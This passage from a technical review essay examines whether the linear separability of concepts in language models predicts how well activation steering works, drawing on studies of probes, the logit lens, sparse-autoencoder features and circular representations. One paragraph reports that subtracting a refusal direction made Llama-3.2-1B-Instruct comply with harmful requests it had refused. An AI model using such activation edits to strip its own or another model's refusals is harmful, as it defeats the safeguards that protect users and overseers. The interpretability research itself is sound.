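| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39; −0.08 to 0.29 | 0.07; −0.05 | 0.33; 0.20 |

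Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, so a straight line accounts for about 58% of the variance. Controlling for layer removes each layer's average, which leaves mainly the differences between datasets. The correlation after this control was 0.74, which is the best single figure for whether better-separated concepts steer better. Controlling for dataset instead compares different layers for the same concept. *Predictable Steering*, by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, makes practical use of a similar pattern and reports that $d'$ reliably identifies the best layer to steer.

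Bhattarai and Alhanai call the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor, but it is only slightly better than directional agreement. Directional agreement was slightly better by rank correlation in all six models.

Manifold capacity predicted steerability less well than the signal-to-noise ratio overall, but its rank correlation with steerability was nearly as strong within each of the three groups of datasets. Intrinsic dimension had almost no relation to steerability after controlling for layer. Its correlation with steerability was mostly negative in the personality datasets and positive in those on truth and safety. These results support what She and colleagues claim about separation, but not what they claim about low dimension, at least when dimension means the intrinsic dimension of the differences.

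The number of data points makes the correlations look more certain than they are. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so 30 layers do not provide 30 independent tests of a concept. For example, the published 95% interval for Qwen 3 14B is 0.72 to 0.82. If only the 38 datasets count as independent, the interval around a correlation of 0.74 is about 0.55 to 0.86, which is wider but still clearly positive.

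Vector length is a problem here too, because $|s|^2$ is the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio. In the personality datasets, the numerator alone had correlations of 0.60 to 0.72 with steerability in the Qwen and Gemma models. In Qwen 3 4B, it predicted steerability better than the full ratio did (0.67 versus 0.58). In the two Llama models, its correlations were only −0.03 and 0.12, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for the full ratio. Dividing by the variance clearly adds information about steerability, but it also makes the ratio a measure of how large the steering push is relative to the usual variation in activations, which may be part of why the ratio predicts steerability.

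### Does separation show how well the vector was estimated?

To investigate why separation predicts steering, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations with a known concept direction $v_0$. Each activation is a sum of features,

$$x = \alpha v_0 + \sum_i \beta_i v_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is higher on average in the positive class. The other features are background. A random selection of 20 to 120 of them is active in each activation, with the same distribution in both classes. The researchers drew 400 pairs, computed the difference of means and measured its cosine with $v_0$, which they call feature recovery and write as $\pi$. They repeated this 6,000 times with different numbers of dimensions and features, different overlaps between features and different gaps between the classes.

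The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with recovery. It had a correlation of only −0.33 with the number of active background features and almost none with the overlap between feature directions. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that steering works better the more closely the steering vector matches the true direction, and that separation predicts steering because it indicates how close the match is.

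The high correlation follows almost directly from the noise in a difference of means, which also makes a direction harder to find when activations vary in many dimensions. Let $V$ be the total variance in the denominator of the signal-to-noise ratio, $n$ the number of pairs and $\delta$ the true distance between the class means. The noise adds about $V/n$ to the squared length of the estimated vector, so

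$$|s|^2 \approx \delta^2 + \frac{V}{n}, \qquad \pi \approx \frac{\delta}{|s|} \approx \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{n\cdot\text{SNR}}}.$$

With 400 pairs, recovery is about 0.71 at a ratio of 0.005 and about 0.97 at a ratio of 0.05. When $n$ is fixed, a higher ratio almost guarantees better recovery, whatever produced the activations.

On this explanation, separation affects how many prompts an experimenter needs to find the direction $v_0$, not the model's capacity to be steered. The direction exists in all the artificial datasets, including those with little separation. A poorly separated concept could steer just as well as a well-separated one if the experimenter added the true direction at the same strength.

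The formula also suggests that random error is too small to explain Braun's results. If each difference is four times as long as the steering vector, a vector from 250 pairs should have a cosine of about 0.97 with the one from unlimited pairs. Braun's tests support this: vectors from 150 pairs usually had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs, which included those 150. The least steerable datasets therefore gave nearly stable vectors, but about half of their answers still moved the wrong way.

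A stable vector can still point in the wrong direction if something else always changes along with the concept. This cannot happen in the artificial data, where background features have the same distribution in both classes, but it can in real datasets. For example, in a set of questions about taking risks, the risky answers might also be worded more confidently. If the difference in wording moves activations as far as the difference in risk, in a perpendicular direction, and the variance stays the same, recovery falls to 0.71 however many questions the experimenter uses. The signal-to-noise ratio doubles, so good separation hides the error.

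Alternatively, there may be no single direction to recover. Braun favours this explanation, arguing that a constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents differently in different contexts. The results across prompt types offer some support, since different types produced vectors with cosines as low as 0.07 to one another but similar effects on average. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 cannot both have a cosine above 0.73 with the same true direction. So either vectors that match the true direction only moderately well can steer about equally, or several directions produce the behaviour.

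The artificial test supports only the link between separation and recovery, because Bhattarai and Alhanai did not steer anything in it. To test the link to steerability, one could recompute the vectors from many more prompts, as with Crystal's early checkpoints, and rescale them to equal length. If poorly separated concepts then steered as well as the others, estimation error would explain the correlation. If they still steered worse, the correlation would have to come from the datasets or from how the model represents and uses the concepts.

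### What multiple-choice tests leave out

Both studies measured steering by the logits of answer letters. A logit difference that rises from −6 to −3 counts as a large effect, although the same answer still has the higher logit. A shift in these logits also doesn't guarantee that the model will show the behaviour in free text, or that its text will stay fluent. Bhattarai and Alhanai point out that stronger separation could come with both better steering and worse writing.

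The studies also used only difference-of-means vectors, for which separation along $s$ is a natural thing to measure. It might be a poor guide to methods that search for a vector by optimising the output, since the best vector for changing an answer need not run between the class means. (Whether a direction is aligned with the output may matter as well, and neither study measured this.)

All of this evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. Braun suggests that separation and steerability may both result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. Testing this would require changing that representation during training, which Braun considers infeasible because nobody can yet identify or control a behaviour's true representation. Changing the training data, as in the experiments with 4chan text, is a more practical substitute.

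### From concepts to training time

Separation can predict which concepts steer better at a given checkpoint without predicting how steerability changes during training. Suppose anger has a $d'$ of 4 and sadness a $d'$ of 2 at both an early and a late checkpoint. At the early checkpoint, the later layers barely respond to either direction, so steerability is 0.2 for anger and 0.1 for sadness. By the late checkpoint, those layers have learned to respond, and steerability is 2 for anger and 1 for sadness. Anger, the better-separated concept, is twice as steerable at both checkpoints. But steerability grows tenfold while separation stays the same, so separation cannot explain when steering begins to work.

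All the models in these comparisons had finished training and had been trained to follow instructions, so their later layers could already turn a wide range of concepts into answers. Early checkpoints may lack this ability, and a comparison of only finished models cannot detect its effect. The control for dataset shows that separation and steerability can vary together for a single concept, but across layers rather than checkpoints. At a later layer, fewer layers remain to act on the added vector, whereas the same layer at a later checkpoint has just as many layers after it, with different parameters.

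The differences between datasets also complicate any comparison with the results of She and colleagues. If some prompts give better vectors at the end of training, they may also give usable vectors earlier. Anger could then appear to become steerable before sadness because its prompts were better, even if the model had learned both emotions at the same time.

Following many concepts through training would allow a stronger test. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, one could compute how much $d'$ and steerability changed for every concept, then subtract the average change across concepts. This removes the general improvement that comes with training and any constant difference between datasets. If separation affects when a concept becomes steerable, the concepts whose separation grew unusually fast should also have become steerable unusually fast. The steering vectors would have to be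 computed from enough prompts to be stable at every checkpoint, and scaled to a fixed length relative to the activations. Otherwise, one could again mistake a better estimate of the vector or a stronger push for a change in the model.

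## Steering tests: separable concepts that cannot be steered, and the reverse

The separation index and the signal-to-noise ratio both describe activations at the layer where the experimenter adds the vector. The effect on the output also depends on how the rest of the model responds, which neither measure covers.

### What an added vector does

Let $z(h)$ be the logit of a token that expresses the concept minus the logit of one that does not, as a function of the activation $h$ at the steered layer. For a small multiplier $\lambda$,

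$$z(h+\lambda s) \approx z(h) + \lambda\, r\cdot s, \qquad r = J^\top\big(g(y^+) - g(y^-)\big),$$

where $g(y^+)$ and $g(y^-)$ are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding. The matrix $J$ gives the sensitivity of the later layers: how much each coordinate of the final activation changes when a coordinate of $h$ changes slightly. Steerability is then roughly the average of $r\cdot s$ over the test prompts. Because $r$ differs between prompts, the same vector can make the intended answer more likely in some and less likely in others.

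The residual stream carries $s$ to the output by addition, so the effect has a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the dot product of $s$ with the difference between the two token vectors. The indirect part comes from whatever the later layers add in response to $s$.

Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for angry texts and −1 for calm texts, and the second has the same distribution in both groups. The logit of "furious" minus the logit of "calm" is three times the second coordinate, so the gradient of this difference is $r = (0, 3)$. A probe on the first coordinate classifies every text correctly. But the difference of means is $s = (2, 0)$, so $r\cdot s = 0$ and adding any multiple of $s$ leaves the logit difference unchanged. Adding $(0, 2)$ instead raises the logit difference by 6, even though the second coordinate doesn't help distinguish angry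 texts from calm ones.

This is compatible with EleutherAI's theorem about the difference of means, which applies only if the later layers' rule predicts the concept better than a constant guess. If angry texts averaged 0.1 on the second coordinate and calm texts −0.1, the steering vector would be (2, 0.2), and a multiplier of 1 would raise the logit difference by 0.6. This effect is small but has the sign the theorem requires. Raising the logit difference by 6 would take a multiplier of 10, which would also move the first coordinate by 20, ten times the gap between the groups. In a real network, a push that large could easily garble the text.

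The product equals $|r||s|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, so steering could begin to work during training in three ways. The steering vector could get longer, the later layers could become more sensitive, or the angle could shrink. Only the first would raise $d'$ along the steering vector.

### Directions for reading and directions for steering

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives an exact theory for the last layer, where only the unembedding remains. It assigns each concept two directions. The reading direction $u$ is the shared direction of token differences such as $g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})$, as in Jiang and colleagues' definition, and it works as a linear probe on the final activation.

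The steering direction $v$ comes from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", that change the probabilities for one concept and leave the others alone. The researchers prove that for a concept $W$,

$$v_W\cdot u_W > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad v_W\cdot u_Z = 0$$

for every other concept $Z$ that can vary freely of $W$. Gender and language can vary freely, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. Adding $v_W$ therefore makes $W$ more likely without affecting the odds for $Z$.

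In two dimensions, let the reading direction be (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language. Adding the gender reading direction to an activation raises the scores for "female" and "French" by 1 each. To leave the language score unchanged, the steering direction for gender has to be perpendicular to (1, 1), so we use (1, −1), which still raises the gender score by 1. The best directions for reading and steering gender are therefore 45 degrees apart.

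Park and colleagues unite the two by changing the inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. They look for a matrix $M$ that makes freely varying concepts perpendicular, in the sense that $u_W^\top M u_Z = 0$. Multiplying by $M$ then turns each reading direction into the steering direction for the same concept. In the example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

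For a real model, they use the inverse of the covariance matrix of all token vectors in the vocabulary. This relies on the assumption that, for a randomly chosen word, freely varying concepts are uncorrelated. The assumption does not determine $M$ completely, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for the remaining choices. (Linear discriminant analysis uses a similar correction the other way round, to turn the difference of means into a direction for reading.)

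They tested the theory on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, differences between word pairs aligned with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The French–Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male–female direction did not. After "Long live the", adding the steering direction for gender at a strength of 0.2 changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen". The odds of "King" against "king" stayed roughly the same, so the steering had little effect on capitalisation.

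The researchers also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under their inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. The steering results are therefore better evidence for the theory than the angles are.

Angles between reading and steering directions also need careful interpretation because they depend on the choice of coordinates. Multiplying all token vectors by an invertible matrix and all final activations by its inverse transpose leaves every prediction unchanged. This preserves linear separability and the effect of adding a steering vector transformed in the same way as the activations, but it does not preserve the angle between the reading and steering directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*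 (2026) therefore treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations are considered the same.

### Readable at every layer, steerable only at some

Most steering takes place before the last layer, and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, by Jayadev Billa, tests whether concepts that a probe can read at those earlier layers can also be steered. Most of the experiments use Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model. The prompts have one-token answers and fall into five families: arithmetic, geography, sequences (such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,"), word changes and analogies. In each family, the steering vector is the mean activation for prompts with one particular answer, such as "November", minus the mean for the rest. Billa added this vector to the activations for prompts with other answers and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose.

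A logistic regression probe had a cross-validated accuracy above 93% at every layer in all five families, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. Probe accuracy was a better guide for arithmetic, where the increases were 0.113 and 0.130.

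The 93% may be less impressive than it sounds. If the probe's task was to tell the target answer from the others, a classifier that always chose "other" would be 97.7% accurate for "November", which was the answer to only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts. AUROC for each layer would show how well the probe separated the classes.

Billa found a better predictor of the steering effect in the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and the unembedding directly to an earlier activation, skipping the layers in between. Logit-lens accuracy is the share of prompts for which the correct answer then scores highest among about 256,000 tokens. It was zero up to layer 15 in every family and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Its rank correlation with the steering effect across layers ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the family. Both increase with depth, but the partial correlation controlling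 for depth was still 0.51.

To compare concepts fairly, Billa wrote 25 further families with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and similar numbers of prompts. For up to 24 of them, a concept's highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect in five models. (The signal-to-noise ratio's rank correlations with steerability were lower, but they came from different concepts and a different measure of steering.)

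The effect also shows up in generated text. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with a vector from London to Paris had no effect at layer 13, but at layer 22 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

Billa defines three regimes by combining the logit lens with a small neural network that adds a learned correction to the activation before the unembedding.

| Neural network finds the answer | Logit lens finds the answer | Prediction |
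|---|---|---|
| No | No | No steering method works |
| Yes | No | Difference of means fails, but nonlinear methods may work |
| Yes | Yes | Difference of means works |

Billa describes concepts in the middle row as nonlinearly encoded, but this doesn't follow, because the logit lens uses only one linear readout, the model's own unembedding. Another linear readout might detect the concept, and Billa's logistic regression probe apparently did. A more cautious description is that the concept is present but its direction does not favour the right tokens.

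Across five sizes of Pythia, larger models had higher logit-lens accuracy, but the gain in steering was less clear.

| Parameters | Mean peak logit-lens accuracy | Mean rise in target probability | Families with peak accuracy above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.055 | 0.011 | 5 of 23 |
| 410 million | 0.075 | 0.038 | 6 of 23 |
| 1 billion | 0.087 | 0.022 | 7 of 23 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.111 | 0.030 | 9 of 23 |
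| 6.9 billion | 0.118 | 0.037 | 9 of 23 |

The last column counts families with high logit-lens accuracy. The paper calls these families "steerable", but the label does not mean that they responded to steering. The steering effect itself more than tripled from the smallest model to the largest, but the 410-million-parameter model already had the highest value.

### How much output alignment explains

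Billa explains the result with the approximation

$$C(h+s) \approx C(h) + C(s),$$

where $C$ is the final normalization followed by the unembedding. If $C(s)$ gives the target token a high score, steering should work. This includes only the direct part of the effect and ignores how the later layers respond to $s$. The score that $C(s)$ gives the target had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the steering effect in three models, lower than logit-lens accuracy did. Yet logit-lens accuracy does not measure the steering vector at all. It measures whether the unsteered activation already points to the right answer.

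Logit-lens accuracy was between 0.47 and 0.95, depending on the family, where the model answered correctly, and at most 0.17 where it answered incorrectly. Logit-lens accuracy may therefore predict steering partly because it indicates whether the model can answer correctly. Comparing how well logit-lens accuracy and the model's own accuracy predict steering would show how much the logit lens adds.

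Some of the correlation also comes from a floor effect. Concepts with a logit-lens accuracy near zero can hardly be steered, and a cluster of such concepts can produce a high correlation by itself. Among families with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Each figure is based on only 9 to 14 families.

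Measuring steering by the change in probability makes the floor effect worse. Raising a token's logit by 2 increases its probability by 0.006 if it starts at 0.001, but by 0.43 if it starts at 0.4. Answers with a low initial probability will therefore seem hard to steer towards even if their logits respond normally.

Billa discusses two exceptions, parity and gender. For parity, logit-lens accuracy reached 0.27, but steering towards "odd" raised that token's probability by less than 0.01. The steering vector was short, and more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than "odd" under $C(s)$. This fits the first-order account, because the vector doesn't point strongly towards the target token even though the model often gets the answer right.

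For gender, logit-lens accuracy was 0.50, and the steering effect reported in the discussion is only 0.012. Billa attributes this small effect to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for an increase. But a given change in logits has the largest effect on probabilities near 0.5. The paper's table of families lists the effect as 0.151, the third largest in the table. If that figure is right, gender is not an exception.

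Refusal is a more serious problem for the idea that only direct alignment matters. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, subtracting a refusal direction worked from the middle layer onward. At layer 13, it made the model comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. Billa argues that a linear separator is not enough for facts, but the paper attributes the success of refusal steering at the middle layer to the direction's separability of 0.988. Separability and the steering effect had a correlation of 0.945 across the layers tested, although four of the eight steering measurements were close to zero.

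A difference in how the later layers respond could explain both results. A factual answer such as "Paris" is a single token, so steering can work through the direct part. Refusal is a decision that the later layers turn into words, so steering at a middle layer can work through the indirect part. Most concepts that interest She and colleagues, such as anger, are more like refusal. Billa's main results cover single-token answers, and extending them systematically to longer text remains future work.

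Steering can be harder at later layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested how much steering strength different features needed. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of features at layer 20 did not respond within the tested range, compared with 46% at layer 36. A vector added at a later layer may align better with the output but need more strength.

### Features that detect words and features that produce them

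Sparse autoencoders separate reading from steering more explicitly. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, whose entries are called features. To read a feature, an encoder calculates its weight from the activation. To steer with it, an experimenter adds the feature's direction to the activation.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B in two ways. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's direction. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how probable the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens became.

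Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Middle layers scored low on both.

A feature in layer 8, for example, responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it did not make the model write "primary". At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". By contrast, a feature in layer 22 that promoted the word "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

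Keeping only features with high output scores made steering more effective. Generated texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 intended tokens without filtering and 1.1 to 1.4 with a score threshold of 0.9. Choosing features at random did not help, and filtering still improved results when the researchers used only late layers.

The reported two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, comes from comparing the paper's scores with earlier published ones. In the paper's own runs, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, factors of 1.9 and 1.2. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features steer badly, so the remaining average covers an easier set than the one used to test other methods.

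The output score comes from a brief steering test, so it predicts longer steering without explaining it. Still, the results show that how well a feature detects a word is a poor guide to whether it can produce that word. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found, using several ranking methods, that adding more top-ranked features did not steadily improve steering, because some had little effect or the wrong effect.

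The "hair" feature can be used for steering, and it may also be readable despite its low input score. That score is based only on the tokens where a feature is active, and a feature that promotes "hair" may be active just before the word, when the model is about to write it. A probe trained with the next word as its label could then find the feature easily. Whether a concept is separable therefore depends on whether the labels describe the text so far or the text that follows.

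### Circles that no single vector can turn

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, studied concepts that need more than one direction to represent. They found that language models place the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama answered 29. Both did much better on similar questions about months.

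To test whether the models use the circle, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to a point on a circle. They then moved that point from one day to another and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they placed the point elsewhere in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

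When the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, 51.4 degrees apart, each day is linearly separable from the other six because a straight line can cut off one corner of a heptagon. But adding a fixed vector shifts the circle instead of rotating it. If the circle has radius 1, adding the vector from its centre to Wednesday moves Monday exactly to Tuesday's angle, while Saturday ends up halfway between Thursday and Friday. A much longer vector would bring almost every day close to Wednesday's angle, but it would also move them far outside the original circle.

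No single vector moves every day of the week to the next. The shift from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the shift from Thursday to Friday, and the seven shifts add up to zero. A difference-of-means vector would therefore be zero, although a rotation could move each day to the next.

Finding a circle does not show that a model can use it for a given task. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and they don't know whether models have few of them or their search method missed them.

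### Where reading and steering coincide

Some of the most relevant positive evidence concerns emotions. Billa cites *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Sofroniew and colleagues. By Billa's account, it found that 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 correspond to linear directions that causally affect behaviour. The emotion representations were concentrated in the middle-to-late layers. The study covers only a finished model, but it suggests that linear steering towards emotions is possible in a model much more capable than Crystal, and for many more than six emotions.

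In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) measured both separability and steering in FLUX.1, a transformer that turns noise into an image over a series of denoising steps. They computed difference-of-means vectors from pairs of prompts with and without a concept, then subtracted them from the activations of the text prompt. In the fast version of the model, this reduced detections of nudity from 612 to 105 on a set of 4,703 prompts.

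At the first denoising step, linear classifiers separated prompts with a concept from prompts without it, with an average AUROC of 0.951 across eight concepts. Separability declined in later steps. The researchers report that separability is high in the same early period when the steering direction is stable and steering is effective.

This coincidence has another possible explanation. Konovalova and colleagues cite an analysis in which the text's share of the influence on the image falls from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the fourth. Changing the text activations late would then have little effect, however separable they were. Some of the separability may also come from the concept's name, which appears in the prompts with that concept. The AUROC was already between 0.87 and 1 in the first block.

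The researchers also tried steering with a classifier's own direction. To remove the cartoon dog Snoopy, they added either this direction or the difference of means, averaged over tokens, at the output of an attention layer. The measured similarity between the images and the word "Snoopy" fell from 28.3 to 23.9 with the classifier's direction and to 22.8 with the difference of means, so the two worked about equally well here. Separate difference vectors for each token worked much better, lowering the similarity to 15.9.

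A classifier can help set how strongly to steer, even when it does not determine the direction. In another test at the same location, scaling the steering strength by a classifier's confidence that the concept was present reduced nudity detections from 230 to 122.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Probes on untrained networks show that a concept can be linearly separable without being steerable. The same seems to be true in some layers of trained models, though Billa's probe results would be stronger with balanced classes.

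Whether steering requires separability depends on how the steering vector is computed. A difference-of-means vector is nonzero only if the class means differ, so part of the link between separation and steering comes from the method. Different means are a much weaker condition than linear separability, though, because two classes can have different means and still overlap heavily.

Steering methods that adapt the push to each input can work even when a concept is not linearly separable. Suppose a concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the output depends on the product of the two coordinates. No straight line separates the two groups, and both groups have a mean of (0, 0). Adding (0, 2) to (1, −1) switches the concept on, but adding it to (−1, 1) moves the output further in the wrong direction. A method that chooses the push for each point can add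 (0, −2) to (−1, 1) instead, which switches the concept on there too.

In principle, then, linear separability is neither necessary nor sufficient for steering. But it is harder to find a real concept that steers well with one fixed vector even though no hyperplane separates it on new examples, and none of these experiments establishes such a case. She and colleagues suggest that steering requires a concept to be separable as well as present. This could still hold as a rule of thumb for fixed vectors, though it would not explain when steering begins.

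Billa varied the size of the model but not the stage of training. The same families could be tested during training, since they have clear answers, the logit lens needs no training, and Pythia's checkpoints are public. Measuring $d'$, logit-lens accuracy and the change in logits at each checkpoint would show whether $d'$ or logit-lens accuracy rises when steering begins to work.
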